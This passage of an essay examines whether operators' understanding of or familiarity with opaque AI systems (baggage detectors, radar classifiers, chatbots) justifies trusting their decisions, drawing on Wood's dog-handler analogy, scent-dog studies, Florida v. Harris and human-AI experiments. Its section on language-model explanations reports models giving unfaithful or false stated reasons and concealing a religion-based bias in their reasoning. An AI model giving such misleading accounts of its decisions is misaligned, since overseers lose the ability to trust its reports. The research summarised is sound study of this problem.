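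She also argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model can never match it perfectly, because an explanation that did would make the original model unnecessary. She recommends using models that people can understand directly, and disputes the common belief that these must be less accurate, especially when the data consist of meaningful categories such as age and criminal history. The three-rule model was as accurate as COMPAS. Neural networks have a bigger advantage with images, although Rudin thinks designers can make even image models partly interpretable without losing accuracy. Her recommendation is therefore easier to follow in a courtroom than at Ben's X-ray machine.

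Wood also worries that military commanders given explainable systems might assume that a person trained on one system can run another, or that anyone who reads the explanations carefully can do the job. They could then treat explainability as a formality and assign operators who cannot tell which explanations to doubt. Wood would prefer each system to have its own handler.

Most of these objections apply to explanations of single outputs and are much weaker against knowledge of a system's limits. An operator can learn before a mission that a radar classifier becomes unreliable at angles far from those in its training data, and can recall this in seconds. Because this knowledge concerns one system, it gives operators no reason to think they can run a different one. Wood himself says that a person overseeing an autonomous aircraft must understand its capabilities and limitations well enough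 to judge its reliability and stop it if necessary. For simpler weapons that do not use opaque AI, he thinks it is enough to know when they will and will not work.

A list of limits, however, leaves out failures that testers have not found, and an update to the detector can make the list wrong. To go beyond the list, an operator needs some idea of why the system fails. Suppose the detector misses blades seen edge-on because they appear only as a thin line. If Ben knows this, he can expect trouble with other thin objects too. He could not have learned this from the heatmap for one bag, but he does not need to follow the network's calculations to understand it. General knowledge of this kind is a better reason to trust him than an ability to explain individual alarms.

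### The reasons that language models give

Tools based on language models can produce a fluent explanation of any output on request. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. They cannot observe faithfulness directly, so they test for it indirectly.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation helps to predict its other answers. For example, they asked a model whether a patient had heart disease and recorded its answer and explanation. Other models then predicted its answer for a slightly different patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation provided:

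gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The explanations reduced prediction errors by 11% to 37% across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. A rise in accuracy from 80% to 85%, for example, would be a 25% reduction. The explanations contained real information, but most of the errors remained.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. An operator who believed the stated principle would have expected it to continue again. The predictors in this study were also AI models, so the results do not show how much the explanations would help or mislead people.

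An explanation can also omit something that affected the decision. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models make decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions, and changed one detail of an application at a time. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion. Where the applicant's religion changed the decision, the model cited it in its reasoning in only 12.4% of responses. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the model treated the applicant's debts as a decisive problem in one but said good credit outweighed them in the other. Each explanation looks sensible alone, so a loan officer reading one application at a time would be unlikely to notice the bias. An effect this small would also be hard to find in the officer's performance record.

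Some of the reasons models give for their choices are false. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, prompted small open models to choose between possible answers to a question, each with a short profile, and to name what was missing from one they had rejected. In about 32% of the rejections that named something specific, that information was already in the profile. A careful operator could catch this error by reading the text. Where the information was missing, Rastogi added a sentence supplying it and repeated the test. In one of three runs, this changed the model's choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but the other two runs were inconclusive.

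It is uncertain whether larger models will solve the problem. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models how an input would have to change for their answer to change, then tested whether that change worked. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. Mayne and colleagues used a different test and found no clear trend with size among commercial models. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests are unsuitable for language models, partly because the same model can give different answers to the same question. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that different tests rely on different assumptions, so conclusions about faithfulness vary between tasks and models.

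A supervisor could learn more about whether an operator understands a tool by adapting Mayne and colleagues' test to people than by listening to the operator repeat the tool's stated reasons. Ben could predict which new X-ray images the detector will mark and how its output would change if a blade were turned edge-on. The supervisor could then run the detector and score his predictions. A perfect score would show only that Ben can predict the detector, and he might still make poor decisions about the bags.

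## The case for trusting familiarity with the system

An operator might pass such a prediction test without being able to explain any of their predictions. After two years with the same detector, Anna may know that it will mark the next bag but have no idea how she knows. Nathan Wood thinks this kind of knowledge matters more in combat than explanations do, and he supports this view with an analogy to dogs.

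### Buddy the Labrador

In his 2024 article on explainable AI, Wood compares an opaque military AI to a combat assault dog. Nobody can extract the exact reasons for what a dog does, but soldiers still work with dogs because long training makes the dogs predictable in most situations. A trained dog can sometimes do something unexpected, and its handler has to recognise when this is likely and keep it on the leash. Wood expects that a responsibly developed AI system will also be generally predictable but sometimes surprise people.

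Predictability depends on who is predicting. An animal psychologist may know more than a handler about what drives dogs in general, but Wood thinks the handler will predict their own dog's behavior better. The handler will also know when the dog reliably misbehaves, which helps in deciding where to take it.

Wood gives the example of his dog, Buddy, who sniffs for six reasons that Wood can tell apart: to explore, to find a place to relieve himself, to follow the scent of a female dog, to check whether there might be food, to hunt for food he knows is there, and to find something disgusting to roll in. If Buddy is hunting for food, Wood has to leash him at once, because some human food can kill a dog. A stranger would just see a dog sniffing. Wood could explain that Buddy sniffs faster and more frantically when he knows there is food, but a stranger who has never seen Buddy's normal sniffing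 has nothing to compare it with. Wood is also sure that he notices cues he could not name.

He concludes that each opaque AI system, or small group of linked systems, should have a dedicated handler who has trained with it. The handler should be able to sense that something is wrong, as pilots and tank crews do with their vehicles, but does not need to follow the system's calculations. He blames the USS Vincennes disaster, in which an American cruiser shot down an airliner, on poor teamwork between people and machines rather than on opacity.

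The comparison with the psychologist is the weakest step, because Wood describes no experiment in which handlers and psychologists predict the same dogs. In a footnote in a later paper, *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026), he concedes that familiarity may not translate directly into predictability and that some technical knowledge is also necessary. Owners may be worse than experts at predicting a dog's behavior but still notice when something is "off" with it. This more modest claim could be enough for an operator like Anna, who does not have to predict every alarm if an uneasy feeling makes her look again at the right bags.

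### Performance trust and moral trust

The 2026 paper also asks what people mean when they say they trust something. For this Wood uses the work of two researchers, Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman. Malle and Ullman (2023), in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, describe how they developed a questionnaire about trust in robots. They started with 62 items and cut them to 16, which HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024) lists in four groups of four:

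| Dimension | Kind of trust | Two of its four items |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Performance | consistent, predictable |
| Capable | Performance | competent, skilled |
| Sincere | Moral | candid, genuine |
| Ethical | Moral | principled, respectable |

Wood points out that a system can do well on one dimension and badly on another. A targeting system might reliably find and hit enemy vehicles without checking whether civilians are nearby. Another might be less reliable at hitting vehicles but more ethical, because it holds fire when civilians are present. Trust also depends on the mission. An army at war might trust a highly lethal drone that a peacekeeping force would find useless or even harmful.

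Wood then argues that an opaque system can earn most kinds of trust. Tests under many conditions can show that it is capable and reliable, and consistent restraint when targets are unclear would be a reason to call it ethical, even if the word is awkward for a machine. Sincerity is harder to establish because it is unclear how a machine could be sincere. He adds that people trust one another on all four dimensions even though they cannot see into each other's minds.

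A supervisor needs both kinds of trust in Anna, but her familiarity with the detector supports only one. Two years at the same machine may make her more capable, but they are no evidence that she would refuse to let a friend's bag through. The questionnaire cannot settle this either, because it measures how much people trust something, not whether their trust is deserved.

### What handlers would do

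In his 2026 paper, Wood describes the handler's work over the life of a system, which he wants to begin while engineers are still training the model. Handlers would learn what data the engineers use, watch the system make mistakes, see how the engineers correct them, and try to trick or "break" it. Someone who buys a fully trained dog cannot expect it to obey, and Wood thinks an army that buys a finished AI system will have a similar problem, because its operators will not know the signs that the system is about to go wrong.

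In the field, an officer could order a handler to carry out a task with the system, but the handler would have to judge whether using it was lawful and safe and would be responsible for the outcome. Wood expects handlers' gut feelings to be particularly useful when there is no time to check data or read explanations. After a mission, handlers would help technicians find faults. They would also learn what the technicians had changed and have some say in any retraining.

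Handlers trained this way would gain a good deal of explanatory understanding. Watching engineers train Shaya's radar classifier, for example, would have taught them which settings its training images left out. Wood's view therefore differs less from the case for understanding than his dog analogy suggests. But he does not require handlers to be able to put everything they know into words. He accepts that explanations might help a handler who already knows the system well, but thinks they might also create a false sense of security and dull the handler's intuitions. He thinks only experiments with real teams can show which effect is larger.

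The arrangement would be expensive, and many organisations could not copy it. An airport usually buys a detector that the manufacturer has already trained, and its screeners may work at several machines. The airport could still let screeners try to fool the detector with test bags, which would give them some of the same experience.

Wood also worries that handlers might become too attached to their machines. He cites a news report about soldiers who worked with bomb-disposal robots. One brought a damaged robot to a repair shop in tears and asked the staff to put "Scooby-Doo" back together. Another ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot, which defeats the purpose of using robots partly to keep soldiers out of danger. Wood suggests pairing the handler with the AI program and loading it into replaceable vehicles, so that the handler keeps the same partner when a vehicle is lost.

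The difficulty remains, because Wood also wants handlers to regard the program as a collaborator, even though he does not think it is an agent. A handler who feels loyal to a program may make excuses for its mistakes, which would undermine the judgement that Wood wants others to rely on.

### When a feel deserves trust

Psychologists have long disagreed about how far to trust intuition. Daniel Kahneman studied its errors, while Gary Klein studied experienced people, such as firefighters, who make good decisions quickly without being able to say how. The two compared their approaches in *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009) and found that they largely agreed. They judge whether an intuition is likely to be right by asking how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had a chance to learn its regularities, not by how sure the person feels, which is not a reliable guide.

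A predictable environment can still involve chance. Kahneman and Klein give the example of poker, where a good player can lose a hand but skill still raises the odds of winning. Learning to play well takes long practice with quick, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, likewise say that experience produces expertise only if the feedback is immediate and accurate and the task is predictable. Kahneman and Klein still differ over cases that only partly meet these conditions. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Klein said that many business intuitions are valuable even though most corporate decisions fall short of the ideal conditions. Kahneman was more wary and would trust experts' intuitions only about things they had dealt with many times, as surgeons have with a particular operation.

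An operator has to learn the regularities of both the cases and the system. Anna has to learn what knives look like in an X-ray and when the detector misses them. A fixed detector is quite regular, since it normally treats the same image the same way each time. But Anna can learn when it fails only if its mistakes coincide with something she can notice. If a radar classifier relies on the ground around a vehicle, an operator who looks only at the vehicle could use it for years without learning when to doubt it.

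AI tasks vary widely in how well they meet the two conditions:

| Task | Is there a stable pattern to learn? | Does the operator soon find out the truth? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding threats in baggage X-rays | Yes, until the detector or the threats change | For flagged bags and projected threats, but not for other bags the operator lets through |
| Recognising vehicles in radar images | Yes, on familiar ground and at familiar angles | Only if someone later gets a good look at the vehicle |
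| Predicting rearrest within two years | To some extent | No, the answer can take two years and exists only for people who go free |
| Ranking people as possible threats | Unclear, because "threat" is partly a judgement | Rarely |
| Predicting an enemy's intentions | Weakly, because the enemy may change plans or try to deceive | Rarely |

A screener's feel for a detector therefore deserves much more trust than an intelligence analyst's feel for a program that predicts enemy plans, even if the analyst has used the program for longer and feels more certain. Wood's proposal to involve handlers in training would give them immediate feedback on test cases, because engineers already know the right answers. But engineers can't provide that feedback on questions they can't answer themselves, and experience with the test cases may be a poor guide to a battlefield that differs from them.

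### Dog handlers who expected a scent

Wood's analogy can be checked against evidence of how well real handlers judge their animals. *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes* (Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer, 2011) tested 18 teams, each made up of a handler and a dog trained to detect drugs, explosives or both. Every team completed two sets of four short searches, for a total of 144. The search areas contained no drugs or explosives, so every alert was wrong.

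In each set of four searches, one had a piece of paper, one had a decoy to attract the dog, one had both in the same place, and one had neither. The researchers falsely told the handlers that the paper marked the location of a scent. If the handlers were relying only on their dogs' behavior, the paper should have made no difference.

The handlers reported 225 alerts, or about one and a half per search. The average number did not differ between the four conditions, but in searches with a paper marker, handlers reported more alerts at the marked spot than elsewhere. They also reported more alerts at the markers than at the hidden sausage and tennis balls used as decoys, according to a passage from the study quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Drug Detection Dogs*. Searches with no alerts were more common when there was no marker.

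There are two possible explanations. The handlers may have cued their dogs unintentionally, as happened with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to have remarkable skills but was responding to the people around it. Or the dogs may have behaved normally, and the handlers may have seen alerts because they expected them. Observing the dogs directly might have settled the question, and *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior* (DeChant, Ford and Hall, 2020) criticises the study for not doing so. It also objects that these handlers had been told a scent was present, whereas handlers in the field are usually unsure. Nobody had published a follow-up.

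DeChant and colleagues tested 20 professional teams and 39 teams that did scent detection as a sport. Each team searched three areas, of which the first two contained one target scent each and the third contained none. The researchers told about half the handlers that there were exactly two targets and told the others nothing. In the empty area, 40% of the professional teams and 51% of the sport teams gave a false alert, with no significant difference between the informed and uninformed handlers. Two of the eight sport handlers who had found both targets and knew there were only two still reported a third.

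This result does not refute the earlier one. DeChant and colleagues did not mislead anyone, and the informed handlers later reported expecting a scent in the third area about as much as the uninformed handlers did. If the information did not change what they believed, the experiment could not show much about the effect of beliefs. Together, the two studies suggest that a handler's strong false belief can influence where alerts occur, but that not knowing the number of targets may do little harm.

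Two other findings from the follow-up matter more for Wood's argument. The professional teams missed half the targets in the first area and 35% in the second. When they missed one, their dogs had sniffed at the target for about nine and a half seconds longer than at a similar spot without a scent, a clue the handlers did not act on. Handlers with more years of experience also did not give significantly fewer false alerts. The samples were small, and years of experience are not the same as years with one dog, but the result is a reason not to treat long service as proof of a good feel.

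### Florida v. Harris

American courts have had to decide what evidence justifies trusting a drug-detection dog and its handler. In 2006 William Wheetley, a sheriff's officer in Florida, stopped Clayton Harris's truck because its licence plate had expired. Wheetley's dog, Aldo, signalled that he smelled drugs at the driver's door. Wheetley searched the truck and found none of the drugs that Aldo had learned to detect, but he found 200 loose pseudoephedrine pills and other ingredients for making methamphetamine. He later stopped Harris again, and Aldo alerted again, but Wheetley searched the truck and found nothing of interest.

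Harris argued that Aldo's first alert had not given Wheetley probable cause, the legal ground he needed for a search. The Florida Supreme Court agreed. It required the state to produce the dog's field performance records, including alerts after which officers found nothing, as well as evidence of training and certification. Wheetley had kept records only of alerts that led to arrests.

The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed this decision in 2013. The Court gave two main reasons in its opinion, which FindLaw reproduces. Probable cause requires only a fair probability, judged from all the circumstances, so courts should not impose a rigid checklist. Field records can also be misleading. If a dog fails to react to a car containing drugs, the officer does not search the car and the miss goes unnoticed. If the dog reacts and the officer finds nothing, the dog may still have been right, because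 the drugs may be well hidden or have left a smell behind. The people who set up a controlled test know where the drugs are, so they can score both kinds of error. The Court therefore considered such tests the better measure of reliability, though it said that field records may sometimes be relevant.

The Court relied on Aldo's training, which included a 120-hour course with another handler, a 40-hour course with Wheetley, and four hours of exercises a week. It did not ask anyone to explain how Aldo recognised a smell, or accept Wheetley's feel for him as sufficient. A defendant may challenge evidence of training by arguing, for example, that the tests were too easy, that the handler cued the dog, or that the team was working in unfamiliar conditions.

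The weekly exercises had a weakness that the Court did not consider. Wheetley hid the drugs himself, so he knew where Aldo should alert and could have cued him unintentionally. The logs also used only two grades, and Aldo received the higher one every day. Harris's lawyers questioned whether there had been enough blind testing, in which the handler does not know where the drugs are, but the Court refused to hear the argument because they had not raised it at trial. A controlled test is better evidence than a field record only if the controls are good. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, submitted a brief asking for background research and national standards to establish the reliability of new investigative techniques.

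The case concerned a roadside search, which legally requires much less certainty than most people would want before a missile strike. But the Court's reasoning about field records also applies to screeners. A record based on searches leaves out whatever a screener missed in unopened bags, and it may count a correct alarm as false if the colleague who searches the bag fails to find a well-hidden blade.

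### How others can test a feel

A supervisor cannot see Anna's feel for the detector, and her confidence is poor evidence of it, so the supervisor has to find out whether it makes a difference. One way would be to show Anna 1,000 images with the detector's outputs and ask her to call each output "fine" or "off" before anyone tells her the answer. Suppose the detector is wrong about 100 of them. Anna says "off" 150 times, and in 60 of those cases the detector is wrong. The chance of an error is then

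- 60 / 150 = 40% when she says "off"
- 40 / 850 = 4.7% when she says "fine"

If Anna's feel were worthless, both figures would be about 10%. She does not have to give reasons for her answers. The supervisor could then give the same images to an equally skilled screener who has never used this detector. If that person did just as well, Anna's success would come from general skill at reading X-rays rather than familiarity with the detector.

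Wood could accept all this and reply that it confuses how people become good operators with how others find out that they are good. Familiarity could be what makes Anna's decisions accurate even if her supervisor learns that they are accurate from a test, just as practice is what makes a pianist good even if the judges find out at an audition. An organisation that only tested people, and kept moving them between systems, might then find that their scores never improved.

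This is a good reply, and it gives familiarity a use that a count of right and wrong answers would miss. Anna's sense that something is off is about the bag in front of her, while her overall accuracy is an average. In the example, the few outputs that seem off to her are about eight times as likely to be wrong as the rest, which helps her decide where to spend time.

But even on this reply, other people need the test. Wood ends his 2026 paper by saying that trust must rest on an intimate sense of a system's reliability, gained through familiarity, and not on an academic understanding of it. That may be right for the handler who trusts the machine, but a commander who trusts the handler has no such sense, and Wood leaves wider public trust in such teams to future research. Until tests show that people who know a system well make better decisions with it, a supervisor can use a person's long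 use of the system to choose whom to test, but should treat it as weak evidence by itself.

### Where dogs and software differ

Some of the benefit of pairing a dog with one handler comes from the dog. In *You Are Not My Handler!*, nine dogs detected significantly more targets with one handler than with another, and three of them did not work for the second handler at all. The dogs were distracted for longer with the second handler, and they found fewer targets the more distracted they were. One handler in *Insights from the field*, a study of handlers' views on testing, contrasted dogs with a gun, which fires the same no matter who holds it. An X-ray detector is like the gun because it will mark the same bag for Anna and for a stranger, so pairing can improve only how Anna interprets it.

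This also means that Anna cannot cue the detector with her posture, although she can still read too much into a faint alarm because she expects a threat. An analyst can cue a chatbot, however, much as a handler can cue a dog. If she asks it why a certain building is a command post, she has already suggested to it that the building is one.

A dog gives its handler more information than an AI system gives its operator. Wood can watch Buddy's pace and posture before anything goes wrong, whereas a screener may get only a red box and perhaps a confidence score. Wood also points out that a dog may fail because it is frightened or frenzied, while an AI system may fail because of a programming error, bad training data or deliberate interference by an enemy. People are used to recognising fear, but poisoned training data may produce no visible sign until the system makes a mistake.

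Software can also exist in many identical copies. Wood warns that a fault in a networked system can spread to many weapons at once, so he wants closer human supervision than animals require. But what one handler learns about a program applies to every copy, so handlers can pool their experience, and a supervisor can test several handlers on the same version. This weakens the case for giving each machine its own handler, but not the case for having handlers specialise in one program.

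Finally, a detector, unlike a dog, can change between two shifts because of an update. Experiments have found that model updates can make people's decisions with a system worse for a time. If handlers were involved in repairs and retraining, as Wood plans, they would at least know that something had changed, but they would not have a feel for the new version. Anna might feel just as sure of herself the next morning, so the supervisor should repeat the "fine" or "off" test before relying on her sense of the detector again.

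## Does understanding a model make its operator more accurate?

If people who understood a system were reliably better at making decisions with it, a supervisor could accept Ben's understanding in place of a long record of scores. Many experiments are relevant, but they usually vary what people see rather than how much they understand. One group gets a system's advice and another gets the same advice with an explanation. When the second group does no better, either the explanation did not improve their understanding or understanding did not help.

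### Decisions before and after advice

The most informative experiments ask for two decisions on each case. The participant gives an answer alone, sees the system's advice, and then answers again. Two rates show how well the person used the advice:

switching rate = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers followed by right advice

holding rate = right first answers kept after wrong advice / all right first answers followed by wrong advice

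An operator who relies on the system appropriately has high switching and holding rates. Suppose Anna judges 20 bags, and the detector is right about 14 of them. On her own, she gets 8 of those 14 right and 4 of the other 6, for a total of 12. After seeing the detector's output, she corrects three of her six mistakes in the first group, so her switching rate is 50%. She keeps only one of her four right answers in the second group, so her holding rate is 25%. She still has 12 right answers, so her accuracy doesn't show that the detector changed six of her decisions.

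Some experiments do not ask participants for a first answer and only compare how often different groups accept right advice and reject wrong advice. This is quicker, but it cannot show whether a participant who agreed with the system changed their mind.

### Drone alerts, used cars and incomes

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) used the two-decision method. Its 57 participants, who all had some experience with AI, checked the same 20 alerts about cyber-attacks on drone networks. The system judged 14 of the alerts correctly. One group saw only the system's verdicts. Another could open a dashboard that charted the data behind each verdict and the changes that would have altered it. The third could ask a chatbot about the same information.

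| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Switching rate | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Holding rate | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Both kinds of explanation helped people correct their own mistakes, but also made them much more likely to abandon a right answer when the system contradicted it. Their overall accuracy improved because the system was right more often than wrong. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's fluent replies made its advice easier to accept without checking the evidence.

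The experiment was small, and because it included only six wrong verdicts, each person's holding rate is based on very few decisions. The researchers compared all three groups at once but did not test the chatbot against the dashboard, so chance could explain the three-point gap in accuracy. The reported test statistics for the reliance measures also look too large for 57 people whose scores varied so much, although the one for accuracy is plausible.

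A larger experiment found a smaller benefit. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced, with advice from a language model that was right 75% of the time. Half the participants also read the model's reasons. Accuracy in such a task depends on three quantities:

accuracy = share of advice that is right × rate of accepting right advice + share that is wrong × rate of rejecting wrong advice

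- without reasons: 0.75 × 69.9% + 0.25 × 40.0% = 62.4%
- with reasons: 0.75 × 74.6% + 0.25 × 37.7% = 65.4%

People who read the reasons were more accurate only because they accepted right advice more often. They were no better at rejecting wrong advice, and both groups scored below the 75% they would have reached by accepting all the advice. The gain in accuracy was only just statistically significant, on a one-sided test for improvement.

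Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants two further assessments, one based only on the car's photographs and one only on its specifications. This raised the acceptance of right advice from 69.8% to 74.7%, but lowered the rejection of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. The increase in acceptance occurred when the two assessments agreed, even though the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement was no evidence that the advice was right. If the system had been right only half the time, the same rates of acceptance and rejection would have reduced accuracy slightly, from 55.9% to 55.3%. A radar operator could have a system that unreliable when its classifier is used on unfamiliar ground.

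Neither experiment told people when the system tends to fail, which is the kind of knowledge Ben has. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) came closer. Its 272 online participants guessed whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year from details such as age, education and working hours. Some had no help, and the rest had advice from a system that was right 80% of the time. The researchers trained a second, simpler model to find groups of people the system was often wrong about. One set of participants could see, next to each piece of advice, how often the system had been right about similar people.

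People who were given information about the system's weak spots averaged 81.5% accuracy, compared with 79.0% for people who saw only the advice and 78.0% for people with no help. Their lead over the people with no help was statistically significant, but the researchers did not test their lead over those with advice alone. Another group, which saw only the system's confidence in each answer, averaged 82.5%. Information about weak spots therefore helped, but a confidence score helped at least as much.

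Behzad and colleagues made the figures misleading for half of the wrong advice. Compared with people who saw only the advice, participants followed wrong advice less often when the figure was low and more often when it was misleadingly high. They used the figures sensibly but could not tell which ones were wrong. The figures were also on the screen for every case, so the experiment does not show whether operators who had learned the model's weaknesses in training would remember the right one when they needed it.

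### The average effect of explanations

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), the most recent meta-analysis, combines 33 studies in which people chose between set answers. It measures effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average scores in standard deviations. People who had advice with explanations did better than people who had no help (g = 0.52), but only slightly better than people who had advice without explanations (g = 0.09, 95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16).

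An effect of 0.09 means that the average person with explanations would outscore about 54% of the people without them, where 50% would mean no benefit. In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, it would correspond to about one percentage point of accuracy. The true effect may be even smaller, because it was 0.28 in the studies Haag rated as having a high risk of bias but 0.05 in those with a low risk, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

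Earlier research reached similar conclusions. According to Mishra and colleagues' summary, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept advice whether it was right or wrong. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 meta-analysis of 74 papers on people working with AI found that teams tended to do better than either partner alone when the person was better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Explanations did not change this. Haag's comparison of advice with and without explanations suggests that any benefit from explanations is very small.

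In other recent experiments, most of the benefit also came from the advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that the AI's prediction produced the main gain in accuracy on a visual reasoning task, with no significant differences between the kinds of support added to it.

The evidence from medicine looks more favourable, though it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) reviews 34 studies that measured the effect of explainable AI on clinicians' decisions. Diagnosis improved in 23 and did not change significantly in four. This count does not reflect the size of each effect, and some of the studies do not separate the explanation from the AI's advice. In one, accuracy in neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5% to 88.5% when doctors received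 both, so the advice may account for most of the gain.

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence that explanations help. Senoner and colleagues reasoned that experts can check a prediction against their own knowledge only if they can see what it is based on. Factory workers inspecting products and radiologists examining chest X-rays both did better when the AI's advice came with heatmaps than when it came without explanation. Both tasks are more like baggage screening than guessing incomes is, and the participants knew the work.

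But expertise does not guarantee this result. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) re-analyses an experiment with expert dermatologists, who did no better with explanations than with the AI's advice alone. Collecting the human and AI judgements separately, and using a tie-breaker when they differed, raised accuracy by three percentage points. A hospital that only wants more accurate diagnoses might therefore gain more from changing how it combines judgements than from explaining the AI to its doctors.

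### Feeling, predicting and deciding

An explanation can make people feel they understand a model, help them predict what it will do, or help them make better decisions. These outcomes do not always occur together.

In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, people who used the chatbot rated their understanding slightly higher than people who used the dashboard (3.78 compared with 3.68) and found the explanations more useful. Yet they kept far fewer of their right answers when the system was wrong, and they were no more accurate overall. In Behzad and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people who saw confidence scores or the system's accuracy on similar cases did better than people with no help, but were no more confident than the other groups that they knew how the system made its suggestions. In both experiments, a supervisor would have learned little about people's accuracy by asking how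 well they understood the system.

Explanations increase people's trust more readily than their accuracy. In the review of medical imaging, 24 of 33 assessments found that explanations increased clinicians' trust or confidence. Explanations written to persuade can do harm. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw only the AI's predictions were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar among people who also read neutral explanations and lower among those who read persuasive ones.

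Asking people to predict a model's output is a stricter test of understanding because their answers can be marked right or wrong. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 200 people watched an AI classify series of measurements, then predicted its classifications from highlights marking the parts of each series that had influenced them. The researchers varied how accurate the highlights were. Less accurate highlights sometimes made people's predictions worse, but even completely accurate ones enabled only some participants to predict the AI well, so a faithful explanation does not guarantee that an operator will understand the model.

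People who can predict a model may not use it better. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with help from a model. Only some could see how the model calculated its price. People who saw a simple model's workings were better at predicting its prices. But people who could see the workings were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. If operators are similar, Ben could pass the prediction test for the detector and still be more likely than Anna to miss its worst errors.

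A later experiment by Kruschel, Rosenberger and Bohlen (2026), *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, had more encouraging results. It used a model that people could understand directly and that made systematic errors for them to find. The 42 participants were significantly more accurate than the model, whether they got help with the explanations from a chatbot or a set of questions and answers. People can evidently correct a model they can understand, at least when its errors follow a pattern. But everyone in the experiment had explanations, so it does not show how well people would have done without them.

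### When the model or its explanation is wrong

People who argue for understanding expect it to help most when a system fails. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested this with 457 hospital clinicians. Without AI, they correctly diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure 73% of the time from written cases with chest X-rays. A standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when it came with heatmaps.

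The researchers also gave the clinicians deliberately biased models, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Accuracy fell by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The heatmaps could show clinicians that the model was using irrelevant parts of the image, but most of the loss of accuracy remained. Adebayo and colleagues' participants were therefore not unusual in failing to detect false cues from explanations.

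Faulty explanations can also do harm when the advice is right. *Don't be Fooled* (2024) reports an experiment with 160 people in which wrong explanations accompanied correct advice. Participants picked up faulty reasoning from the explanations, performed worse with the AI, and afterwards knew less about how to do the task. This could go unnoticed for some time in an ordinary performance record, because an operator who kept accepting correct advice would score well. The damage might appear only once they had to work without the system or overrule it.

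### Radiologists' experience

A supervisor who has no scores for an operator might rely on the operator's years of experience or previous use of AI. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) tested both substitutes in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, using the work of 140 radiologists who examined chest X-rays with and without AI help. The radiologists estimated the probability, from 0 to 100, that each of 15 findings was present. The researchers measured error as the distance between this estimate and a reference probability.

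The AI made some radiologists more accurate and others less accurate. It reduced one radiologist's average error by 1.4 points and increased another's by 1.3. Average errors without AI ranged from about 6 to 14 points, so these changes were large enough to change how radiologists ranked against their colleagues. The half who benefited more from AI improved by 0.47 points on average, while the other half got worse by 0.36.

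The radiologists' backgrounds did not predict who would benefit more from AI assistance. Yu and colleagues used years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools to divide the radiologists into a group expected to benefit more and a group expected to benefit less. The two groups improved by 0.07 and 0.09 points, which is no real difference. Each characteristic was also a poor predictor on its own.

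Skill without AI did not predict the benefit either. Weaker radiologists seemed to gain more when the researchers measured skill and benefit on the same X-rays, but the pattern disappeared when they used a different set for each. The pattern was due to luck, because someone who does badly on a few cases by bad luck will usually do better the next time, with or without help. A supervisor comparing an operator's scores before and after introducing a detector could mistake this kind of improvement for a benefit of the detector.

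Radiologists who were more accurate without AI generally remained more accurate with it. A supervisor can therefore use scores from unaided work to help choose a good operator, although those scores do not show whether the AI improves that operator's decisions.

The AI's own accuracy mattered much more than any of these characteristics. When its estimate was within 20 points of the reference, radiologists' errors fell by 0.7 points on average. When it was off by more than 80 points, which was rare, their errors rose by almost 17. Experienced specialists did not catch enough of the AI's worst mistakes. Yu and colleagues recommend testing each radiologist with the AI on realistic cases before deciding who should use it.

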